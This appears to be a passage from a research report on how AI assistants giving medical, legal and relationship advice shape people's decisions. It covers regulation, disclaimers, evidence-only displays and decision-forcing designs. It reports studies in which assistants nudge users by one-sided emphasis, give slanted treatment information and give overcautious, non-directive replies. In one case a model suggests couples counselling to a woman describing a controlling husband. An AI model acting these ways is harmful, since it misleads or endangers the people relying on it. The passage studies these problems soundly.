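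European law has nearly the same wording but the opposite effect. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software intended to provide information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. An outside body must assess products in class IIa or above. The class rises with the harm a decision could cause. An app sold for deciding between hernia surgery and waiting would probably be in class IIb, even if it only stated facts, because a bad decision could lead to an operation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rule.

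American and European regulators start with the maker's intended purpose, which they infer largely from labels, instructions and advertising. A company that describes its assistant as a general source of information can therefore argue that the assistant has no medical purpose and falls outside both regulatory systems, even though millions of people use it for medical decisions. That argument is harder to make once the company invites users to connect their medical records.

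| Rule | What it restricts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policy, 2026 | Tools that give others licensed advice without a professional | How a customer uses the model |
| OpenAI Model Spec, 2025 | Definitive advice that a professional should give | Wording of the answer |
| California AB 489 | False suggestions of a medical licence | Wording of the product |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapy by AI without a clinician | How people use the product |
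| US device law | Diagnostic and treatment software, with an exclusion for some tools | Stated purpose and who receives the recommendation |
| EU Rule 11 | Software that informs medical decisions | Stated purpose and possible harm |

None of these rules prevents an answer from giving four sentences to one risk and half a sentence to another. An assistant could follow all of them and still move the roofer towards surgery by emphasis alone, because the facts it selects can imply a recommendation it never states.

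Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That is nearly a legal definition of undue influence, and it applies whether or not the system recommends anything. But because the ban is limited to those techniques, it would probably cover an assistant that a company had told to hide a drug's risks, but not one that had picked up a habit of giving one-sided information in training.

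#### Who sues?

Nippon Life, the insurer in the dispute over ChatGPT user Graciela Dela Torre's settlement, has sued OpenAI, accusing it of practising law in Illinois without a licence. The insurer says it had to pay to defend itself against her filings. OpenAI's terms of use may not protect it much, because Nippon Life's complaint does not depend on any agreement to use ChatGPT. A ruling for the insurer would give developers a reason to make assistants more cautious about litigation, though the insurer's interest is in fewer lawsuits rather than better decisions by the people who bring them.

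American regulators can also use consumer law to punish false claims about a product. The Federal Trade Commission pursued DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", because it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 and to notify past subscribers. This approach doesn't protect users from bad answers if the company made no promises about its product.

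A New York Senate bill introduced in 2025 would go further by making a chatbot's owner liable if the chatbot gave a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. The owner could not avoid liability merely by telling users they were talking to a machine. Because the bill covers information, it would close the loophole left by rules that ban only advice. It might also discourage developers from letting chatbots explain an eviction notice to a tenant who has nobody else to ask.

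### What a disclaimer does for the company

Lawyers who commented on OpenAI's 2025 policy mostly saw it as protection for OpenAI. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg Government that the company wanted to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Davis explained that this might work because a malpractice claim usually requires some kind of agreement to give legal advice, and a company that has said from the outset that it gives none is harder to sue. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, thought OpenAI might even countersue a user for breaking its terms, but doubted that anyone could yet know whether the wording would hold up in court.

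Roberts expected the policy to hurt people who represent themselves, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice. If he is right, the clause changes who bears the loss from a mistake but doesn't make mistakes less likely. It might even make them slightly more likely, since a company that doesn't expect to pay for bad answers has less reason to prevent them.

A clause in the terms of use cannot inform people who don't read the terms. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a fictitious social network, 98% missed a clause in its terms that required them to hand over their first-born child. Those students had little at stake, but people with a sick child or a court date are unlikely to read usage policies more patiently. A warning has little chance of informing them unless it appears next to the answer.

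### Disclaimers are disappearing from the answers

Sonali Sharma and colleagues at Stanford put 500 medical questions to models and measured how often the answers included a warning that the output was not professional medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 0.97% for models from 2025. When the researchers asked models to interpret medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

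The models dropped warnings even on high-stakes questions. Answers about emergencies and about combining medicines were among the least likely to include one, while answers about mental health were more likely to. The models also gave fewer disclaimers as their readings of medical images became more accurate. Greater accuracy may make warnings less necessary on average, but it doesn't help a patient whose scan the model has misread.

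OpenAI's rule of October 2025 called for a concise disclaimer on medical, legal and financial matters, but the assistant could comply by recommending a professional where appropriate, without saying anything about itself. These figures therefore don't quite show that OpenAI's models ignored the rule. Models still often recommend professionals, as ChatGPT Health did in the tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues even when patients could have managed at home. ChatGPT also has a general notice, separate from the model's responses, that users should check important facts.

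### Do warnings change what people do?

Several of the experiments described earlier included a warning, but people were still easy to influence. Patients in the Sichuan hospital trial had a constant reminder on the screen, and Jones and colleagues told participants that their adviser might be wrong. Neither experiment had a group without a warning, so we can't tell how much the warnings reduced the influence.

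Salvi and colleagues compared groups with and without a warning, and the difference in how many people chose sponsored books could be due to chance. Even if the difference was real, the warning and label removed only about one-seventh of the effect of persuasion, measured from the 20% expected if people chose at random.

The best direct test of how a disclaimer affects reliance is an experiment by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson with 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers tested three interventions to discourage blind acceptance, including a disclaimer urging people to check the advice. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants also became more confident after accepting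 wrong advice or rejecting correct advice.

Kerstin Denecke and Elia Gabarron tested disclaimers on 115 people with 15 scenarios and found mixed effects. With so few people, the mixed results could reflect real differences between the scenarios or noise.

#### Why general suspicion can backfire

A warning that makes people equally suspicious of every answer can reduce errors of one kind and add errors of another. Take again the 60 users who disagree with an assistant that is right 40 times and wrong 20 times. Suppose a disclaimer makes everyone a third less likely to switch:

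| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by the assistant (of 40) | 30 | 20 |
| Misled by the assistant (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Right answers in total (of 60) | 38 | 32 |

The disclaimer prevented four mistakes but caused ten. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would report that it had fallen by a third. If the assistant had been right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements, the same disclaimer would have raised the number of right answers from 31 to 34. A blanket warning therefore helps when the assistant is usually wrong in disagreements, but as the assistant improves, the warning leads people to reject more good answers.

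A warning would help if it marked the answers most likely to be wrong. Imagine 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. If all 1,000 carry a warning, an answer with a warning still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the assistant could instead put the warning on 80 of the wrong answers and only 90 of the right ones, an answer with a warning would have a 47% chance of being wrong (80 ÷ 170), and one without it a 2.4% chance (20 ÷ 830).

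An experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues gives some support to this idea. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a language model whose answers sometimes began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". With these phrases, participants agreed with the model less often and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The benefit depends on the model expressing doubt when its answer is wrong, and a model can give a wrong answer confidently.

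Warning about only some dangers can make others seem safer. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged false headlines without warnings to be more accurate, presumably because they assumed someone had checked them. Similarly, a user who has seen an assistant warn about a dangerous drug combination might assume that an answer about another combination is safe because it has no warning. That would be a serious mistake, because Sharma and colleagues found that disclaimers were rare and oddly distributed.

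### How people stop seeing a warning

People pay less attention to something they see repeatedly without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply when people saw the same computer security warning a second time, but dropped less when the warning changed its appearance. A disclaimer that stays in the same place below every conversation, whether the question is about a recipe or a blood thinner, creates nearly ideal conditions for habituation.

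Some warnings work despite habituation. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's, and they heeded most warnings about malicious software in both browsers. These warnings appeared only when the browser had detected a specific problem, and they interrupted people, who then had to decide whether to continue. A permanent notice has neither advantage, so the browser results are weak evidence that one would work.

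Americans also constantly see a legal notice on dietary supplements. Under a 1994 law, a company may claim that a supplement supports some function of the body if the label says that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to treat or prevent disease. The law resembles the information-only rule for assistants, because the seller avoids the forbidden kind of statement, adds a disclaimer, and leaves customers to draw their own conclusion. Someone who buys a pill that "supports joint health" may well expect it to help with arthritis. A 2015 research review by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that these notices do not reliably communicate what legislators intended.

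### Warnings can make a source look honest

A person who admits a weakness often seems more trustworthy. In a 2006 meta-analysis of advertising experiments, Martin Eisend found that mentioning a drawback made advertisers more credible. An assistant that says it can make mistakes might also seem more credible, especially if it then answers fluently and at length. But this evidence is indirect, and risk messages about AI health information lowered trust in one experiment described earlier.

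Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005 that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when they did not have to disclose this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Participants who were told about the incentive discounted the advice, but too little to offset the greater exaggeration. They estimated about $18, compared with about $17 among those who were not told.

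The advisers may have exaggerated because they felt that a fair warning entitled them to, or because they expected people to discount their advice. The same problem can arise with a language model even if it doesn't feel entitled to anything. A company that has labelled its answers "not advice" may decide that it can safely let the assistant say more, and users who have seen the label many times may not discount the answers at all. The experiment concerned a financial conflict of interest, so it applies most directly to sponsored answers and less to an assistant that makes honest mistakes.

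In later experiments, Sunita Sah and colleagues found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but followed it more often, partly because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. That pressure is probably much weaker with a machine, because nobody needs to worry about insulting it. The result is still a reason not to judge a disclaimer by how much it lowers trust, since people can distrust advice and follow it anyway.

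The House of Lords faced a similar problem in *Etridge*, where wives had guaranteed their husbands' debts. It decided that a line of small print was not enough to protect the banks. A bank could normally rely on the guarantee if a solicitor confirmed having advised the wife. The solicitor had to meet her without her husband, explain the risks in plain language and make clear that she had a choice. An assistant's advice to see a professional has the same purpose, but the judges required the meeting to take place, while the roofer can decide without seeing anyone. People who turned to an assistant because they could not afford a lawyer or a doctor cannot follow that advice.

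## Do people decide better when the assistant leaves out its recommendation?

A disclaimer warns people about an answer without changing it. The information-only rule goes further and removes the recommendation. Researchers were testing this idea on pilots and radar operators decades before people could ask chatbots for medical advice. They compared status displays, which show the state of a system, such as where ice is forming on an aircraft, with command displays, which tell the operator what to do about it.

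In 1990, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury had people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task with help from a computer that sometimes made mistakes. Some saw information about each aircraft, some saw a recommended identification, and some saw both. The type of help made little difference when the computer was right, but when it was wrong, people who had seen only the information did better than those who had seen a recommendation.

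In Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when they were accurate, but pilots who received inaccurate help did worse than those with no display. The harm was especially large with command displays and unfamiliar icing.

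Leaving out the command therefore reduced the damage from errors without removing it. A pilot who reads that the ice is on the tail, when it is on the wings, may still carry out the procedure for tail icing. Status displays may have done less harm because pilots had to work out the response themselves, which gave them time to notice that the display did not match how the aircraft was flying. Linda Onnasch and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014 when they combined 18 experiments on automation. More automation helped people while it worked and hurt them more when it failed, and the harm seemed to grow most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action.

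Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. No aid is, so their advice amounts to a general case for the information-only role. But the better choice also depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose pilots handle 90% of encounters well with an accurate command display and 20% with an inaccurate one, and that the figures for a status display are 85% and 45%. If *a* is the share of the time that the aid is right, the command display gives better results when

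90*a* + 20(1 − *a*) > 85*a* + 45(1 − *a*)

which is true when *a* is above 5/6, or about 83%. On these invented figures, an aid that was right 95% of the time would do more good by giving commands, and one that was right 70% of the time would do more good by showing the status. A designer who considered one crash worse than several clumsy landings would set the bar higher. Still, as assistants become more accurate, leaving out the recommendation is likely to cost more good decisions on average.

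Training also affects whether people can act on information without a recommendation. A pilot who learns that the tail is icing up knows the procedure, but someone without medical training who reads that a hernia has become "irreducible", meaning that the bulge no longer slips back, may not know that this can be a reason to go to hospital that night.

### Explanations without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people think harder when they have to draw the conclusion themselves. Participants chose which of two pictured meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each of eight nutrition facts came up three times, first without help, then sometimes with help from a simulated AI, and finally without help again to test what people had learned. In one experiment, with 251 people, the AI marked the right meal and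 gave an explanation, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. In another, with 221 people, it gave only the explanation.

The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement people achieved:

improvement = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 60% to 76% correct has made 0.4 of the possible improvement. If the score fell, the researchers divided the fall by the first score instead.

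| Help | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 |
| No AI help, same experiment | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 |
| No AI help, same experiment | 0.158 | 0.138 |

Both kinds of help led to better choices at the time, but only the explanation by itself reliably left people knowing more afterwards. Gajos and Mamykina found the same result when they repeated the experiment with new participants. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes the usual interpretation, which is that people given only an explanation have to reach a decision themselves, whereas people given a recommendation are "served the answer".

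The experiments do not show that people choose better without a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina never compared the two kinds of help within one experiment. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the second were paid online workers, so the gap between 0.341 and 0.422 could reflect who took part. More importantly, nobody could over-rely on the AI because it was always right.

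The explanations were also close to recommendations. If only one of the two meals contains avocado, a remark about the fat in avocados nearly reveals the answer, as does telling the roofer that "surgeons generally advise repair for people who lift heavy loads." Even so, people who enjoy thinking hard learned more from the explanation alone (0.388) than people who do not (0.255). An assistant that leaves users to finish the reasoning may be least helpful to those who dislike reasoning or are too ill or frightened to do much of it. The main advantage in this study was learning for future decisions, which matters less to someone who will decide about hernia surgery once.

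### Evidence for and against every option

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared showing people an AI's recommendation and evidence with showing them evidence alone. They gave 302 people descriptions of 12 houses from Ames, Iowa, and asked whether each had sold for a low, medium or high price. They chose the houses so that the AI was right about six and wrong about six. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a prediction.

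The evidence consisted of a weight for each of six features, such as the age of the house or the quality of construction:

weight of evidence = log (chance of the feature if the price is high ÷ chance of the feature if it is not)

and likewise for low and medium prices. Suppose 60% of expensive houses are well built, compared with 15% of the others. Good construction is then four times as likely in an expensive house, and its weight is log 4, or about 1.4. A positive weight supports the price and a negative one counts against it. The weights of all six features can simply be added, provided that the features vary independently of one another.

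Le and colleagues report over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Putting their figures side by side shows how well each group distinguished the AI's good predictions from its bad ones:

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8 points | 17.9 |
| Its evidence only | 58.8% | 54.2% | 5 points | 18.6 |
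| Evidence for every price | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22 points | 18.1 |

People who saw the AI's prediction mostly went along with it, whether it was right or wrong. Showing only the evidence for that prediction made people agree with the AI less often in both cases, much like a blanket disclaimer, which makes everybody a little more suspicious. Showing evidence for every price reduced agreement with wrong predictions just as much but kept most of the agreement with right ones, and people took no longer to decide. This is the best experimental support for evidence-only assistance, but no group worked without the AI, and people who never saw its prediction must sometimes have agreed with it by coincidence.

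The second group had an unusually hard task, because they saw the evidence without knowing which price it supported. When Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to explain their choices, many in this group had ignored the evidence and relied on what they already knew about houses. The link between the evidence and the possible answers was much clearer in the meal experiments, which may be why explanations alone worked better there.

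Participants also stated how likely they thought each answer was to be right. The researchers squared the difference between this likelihood and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and averaged over the 12 houses, so lower scores are better. People with evidence for every price scored 0.267, compared with 0.290 and 0.295 in the other groups, which is a small but reliable improvement. Someone who knew nothing about houses would score 0.25 by giving every answer a likelihood of 50%, so even in the best group people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

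Evidence can also mislead without a recommendation. One house was expensive, but every feature appeared to support a medium price, and the evidence against a high price was strong. Everyone who saw this evidence chose "medium". Le and colleagues call it deceptive evidence, although nobody meant to deceive, and they have no remedy yet. The equivalent for the roofer would be a table of benefits and harms that looks balanced but uses figures from younger patients with desk jobs.

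Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls tools that help people reason but stop before the conclusion "pre-conclusive". Koon contrasts them with systems that "recommend and defend", and suggests that people who direct the reasoning themselves may regret the decision less if it turns out badly. That seems plausible for a patient with lasting pain after an operation, but Koon offers it as a design principle and does not test it. The opposite could also be true, since some people find a bad outcome easier to bear when an expert told them to take the risk.

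### How a red label can replace a recommendation

Airline pilots are a harder test than people guessing house prices, because they know their work well enough to reject bad advice. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots fly three emergencies in a simulator and decide where to land. All had a table of nearby airports with the weather, runway and fuel figures. Eight pilots had only the table, and three other groups of eight each also had a different kind of computer support.

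In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but Hanover was filling up as many other flights headed there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the data in its table, which did not include traffic. They counted choosing Hanover without considering the traffic as over-reliance.

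| Support | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Coloured hints, no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Hints before the emergency, recommendations during it | 3 of 8 |

The recommendations clearly did harm here, as the difference between six pilots and one is unlikely to be chance. The evidence that hints were safer than recommendations is much weaker, because those groups differed by only two pilots. The hints were also a sort of recommendation, since they marked possible problems in yellow or red. One of these problems was a slightly wet runway in Berlin. Pilots with the plain table called the runway harmless or did not mention it. Pilots with the hints also judged it harmless, but several still found the red hard to ignore. One said they had looked at Hanover because red "doesn't look so good".

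The label accurately described the runway as wet, and nobody had told the pilots to avoid Berlin. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flying hours, but the colour still influenced some of them, just as four sentences on trapped bowel influenced the roofer. An assistant could have the same effect by putting a warning sign beside one treatment but not another.

A bad recommendation does not always lead to a bad decision, and a questionable one may turn out to be good. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Casablanca, which the researchers had expected pilots to resist because an earlier group had preferred to stay in Europe. Because Casablanca was about ten minutes closer, all but one of the 32 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight who had only the table and no recommendation.

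After an engine failure, pilots decided about 85 seconds faster with recommendations than with the plain table, and about 99 seconds faster with hints, so recommendations saved no time compared with hints. Pilots who first saw a recommendation during an emergency had to spend time checking it. In the non-urgent Hamburg scenario, the type of support made no measurable difference.

When the researchers asked what had helped most, 30 of the 32 pilots mentioned having so much information in one place. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. These answers suggest that having the information in one place helps modestly, even without any AI judgement. Seven of the eight pilots with only the table avoided Hanover, most of them because they had thought of the traffic.

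### Do people read the evidence?

Evidence can protect people only if they look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. Participants saw an AI's verdict on each claim, which was wrong half the time, and could click to open two documents it was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They had up to five minutes per claim, and the task took half an hour on average.

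Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more often than anything else. They accepted 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, a far larger difference than in the house-price experiment. The difference was about the same whether or not the AI gave a written explanation of its verdict. But 83% of people without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of people given each of two kinds of explanation. Some people evidently read the explanation instead of the evidence.

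Warren and colleagues showed everybody the verdict, so we cannot tell from their study what would have happened without it, though their early testing offers a hint. They first asked a few testers to decide whether the claims were true, and the testers concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict. Choosing "Do more research" also had no downside in this experiment, whereas a patient with a painful lump at midnight who chose it would have to wait.

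The participants were not experts in weighing evidence either. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some people tried to guess the sources from the style of the text or trusted a document more because it contained statistics. An assistant that lacked good evidence could therefore still impress people with precise figures.

None of these participants talked with the AI or faced a decision of their own. They landed simulated aircraft, priced houses or compared other people's lunches. The closest test with human doctors is a 2002 experiment by Andrea Gurmankin and colleagues, in which people imagined having medical problems for which one choice was plainly best for their health. They were less likely to make that choice when a doctor recommended against it. This result fits the others, but the decisions were hypothetical. Nobody appears to have randomly given patients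 with a real decision either frank recommendations or evidence alone from the same assistant, and then checked which group chose better.

### Four kinds of doctor

Doctors have argued about the same choice for much longer. In 1992, Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the relationship between doctor and patient. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025) uses these models to compare ways an assistant might talk to patients. The third column gives invented examples of what the roofer might hear.

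| Model | What the doctor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Decides what is best and secures agreement | "You need the repair, and I can do it in March." |
| Informative | Supplies the facts and leaves the choice to the patient | "These are the risks of each option." |
| Interpretive | Also helps patients work out what they value | "You keep coming back to lost wages. Is that your main worry?" |
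| Deliberative | Also discusses which values deserve most weight, and may try to persuade | "I think you are giving one month's wages too much weight." |

An information-only assistant follows the informative model, which suits a patient who knows what matters to them and lacks only facts. It offers little to someone who has all the figures and still cannot tell which risk they would rather live with. The Emanuels preferred the deliberative model, although a patient may find it hard to resist a doctor who argues for one course, even if the decision is formally the patient's.

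Zohny and colleagues had GPT-4 write a conversation in each style for a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5 cm breast tumour. The paternalistic doctor recommended removing the whole breast, and the deliberative one recommended removing only the tumour, followed by radiotherapy. The informative doctor, who was supposed to convey facts, said that removing the breast "may provide peace of mind". Trials that followed women for 20 years found that they lived equally long after either operation, provided that radiotherapy followed the smaller one. The published extract does not include this finding, and a frightened patient could easily take "peace of mind" to mean a better chance of survival. This is one sample conversation with no real patient, but it shows that an answer can hint at a choice without recommending one.

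Zohny and colleagues propose letting patients choose the style they want. In a survey of 2,765 American adults that Wendy Levinson and colleagues published in 2005, 96% wanted doctors to offer them options and ask their opinion, yet 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. An assistant that never gives its recommendation withholds something that this 52% want from their doctors.

But people may choose the style that protects them least. As Zohny and colleagues point out, someone who values independence might choose the informative style and keep a false belief that a more forthcoming doctor would have challenged. Someone who tends to defer might choose the paternalistic style and stop thinking about the decision. Patients who see human doctors at least encounter a mix of styles by chance.

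### Should an assistant give frank advice?

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in their training, leans towards advice that is frank, fitted to a person's situation and free of "defensive caution", and it says that unhelpful answers have real downsides. It also instructs Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and to be wary of promoting its own views. These two aims conflict when the roofer asks what to do, and Claude has to judge which matters more. OpenAI's 2025 rule against definitive advice gave caution more weight than the constitution does.

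#### People with nobody else to ask

Supporters of frank advice can point out that withholding it hurts some people much more than others. The roofer can ask a surgeon for a recommendation in the morning, but a tenant with a court date and no lawyer has to act on whatever the assistant provides. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, participants were often shown the right possibility and still chose the wrong level of care, so people can make bad decisions even when they have good information.

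These people also have nobody to catch a mistake. A surgeon may catch a wrong recommendation about the roofer's hernia, but the tenant may act on bad advice the same afternoon. Whether this risk outweighs the benefit of a recommendation depends on what the person would do without one. An assistant that is right four times in five about whether a symptom needs a doctor is worse than a good doctor but may be better than a worried person guessing. The type of mistake also matters, because wrongly sending somebody to hospital usually wastes an evening and some money, while wrongly telling them to stay at home can do far more harm.

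Refusing to direct people can also be harmful. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four inexpensive models' answers to 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships with the highest-voted human replies. The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as people did. But the human replies contained about five phrases that encouraged or permitted action, such as "you can leave", for every one that affirmed a feeling or a value, such as "you deserve respect". The models used about four affirming phrases for every one about action.

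The gap between the models and the human replies was widest where forum users most agreed that the poster should leave. Van Nuenen identified 153 posts, many about controlling partners or infidelity, on which at least 70% of the human replies favoured leaving. The top human replies scored 0.87 on a scale of how strongly the wording favoured leaving, while the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. This does not seem to be because the models failed to detect the problem. On posts that all four models had classified as describing harm, they still averaged 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the human replies.

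The gap doesn't show that the models were wrong to be cautious. Reddit is a poor standard for good advice, as van Nuenen acknowledges. Its users vote for blunt replies, hear one side of the story and don't have to live with the result. Leaving may also be impossible for someone without money or somewhere to go. The models were small and cheap, and the study counted words and didn't track what anyone did.

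GPT-4.1-nano's answer to one woman is harder to defend. She wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the shop. The top reply told her to start making an exit plan. The model suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. This is softer than firmly advising her to leave, but it is still a recommendation. It assumes that she will stay, and it may have been more dangerous. The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States advises against couples counselling with an abusive partner because it can put the victim at greater risk.

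#### Advice that people can argue with

An explicit recommendation also gives people something to dispute, unlike a slanted selection of facts. If the assistant recommends surgery because the roofer's job involves heavy lifting, the roofer can reply that retirement is six months away.

People can question a recommendation that is stated openly, but experiments suggest that they do so less than one would hope. In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, many participants gave up correct answers after a discussion in which they were free to object. In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, people were more likely to pick the promoted fund when the adviser clearly recommended it.

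Stating a recommendation openly has a second advantage, however, because other people can check it. The roofer can show it to the surgeon, and a regulator can collect a hundred such recommendations and see how many were sound. Researchers had to analyse a large number of the Sichuan assistant's messages to find the slant in its treatment of medicines and tests. Open recommendations may therefore improve accountability more than they help the person receiving them.

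#### The same mistake a million times

Opponents of frank advice worry most about scale. A surgeon who operates too readily affects perhaps a few hundred patients a year, and a second opinion has a fair chance of exposing the problem because another surgeon may be too reluctant. If a million people ask the same model, it can push all of them in the same direction, and asking it again provides little independent check. Anthropic's constitution also recognises that copies of a model share the same weights, so their mistakes are correlated and add up.

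An assistant that leaves out its recommendation can still repeat the same mistake a million times by omitting the same fact. The developer can correct a shared mistake for everyone at once, whereas nobody can retrain a thousand surgeons overnight. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and a missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong recommendation.

#### When people want different things

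The best argument against giving a recommendation is that no single one suits everybody. Of the 100 hernia patients in the earlier example, 60 cared most about avoiding an operation and 40 about avoiding an emergency. Without help, 70 made the choice that matched their priority. If an assistant told all 100 to wait and all obeyed, only 60 would have the option that matched their priority. The advice would leave the group worse off than no advice, even though waiting is the right choice for the majority.

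A defender of frank advice can reply that the assistant could make its recommendation conditional: "If you mainly want to avoid an operation, wait. If an emergency frightens you more, have the repair." All patients who know their own priorities could then choose correctly. This is close to the interpretive model, and the assistant still takes a definite view on which choice fits each priority, which the roofer can check with the surgeon. Conditional advice helps less if the roofer has no settled priority, or if the assistant's earlier questions have just created one.

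People who write medical guidelines already distinguish these cases. Under GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence and advice, a strong recommendation means that nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment, while a conditional one means that many would and many would not, so the doctor should help each patient decide. If the roofer's bulge has become hard, painful and impossible to push back, hardly any well-informed patient would choose to go to bed rather than get emergency care, and an assistant that only lists possible causes leaves out the advice the roofer most needs. If the bulge is small and painless, firmly recommending surgery would substitute the assistant's priorities for the roofer's. To apply this distinction, an assistant would first have to recognise which case it was dealing with, and ChatGPT Health's answers about severe asthma show that an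 assistant can mistake an emergency for something that can wait.

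## Which other design measures help people use an assistant's information well?

Even an assistant that can tell an emergency from an open choice will sometimes give wrong or one-sided answers. Developers can reduce the harm by changing when an answer appears, how the assistant expresses doubt and how easily people can check the answer. A good measure leads people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, but few of the measures researchers have tested clearly do this.

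### Deciding before the answer appears

An assistant could ask the roofer which option they favour before giving any information about hernias. People who have already formed a view can compare it with the answer and may notice a conflict. Researchers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts people's habits and makes them think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as aviation and medicine, where a doctor may have to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

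*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary displays showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

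| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance on this measure, but the overall score hardly changed, which implies that people did worse when the AI was right. When the researchers counted the whole swap, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

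People tended to dislike and distrust the designs that protected them. The benefit on the whole swap was also clear only for people who enjoy thinking hard. Their share of right answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%.

A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to consult a colleague when they disagreed with it. Deciding first is also weak protection against a persuasive conversation. In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone answered alone and rated their confidence before the conversation, and many still abandoned correct answers. For the roofer, the main benefit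 of deciding first may be a record of their initial view, which would show how much the conversation changed it.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

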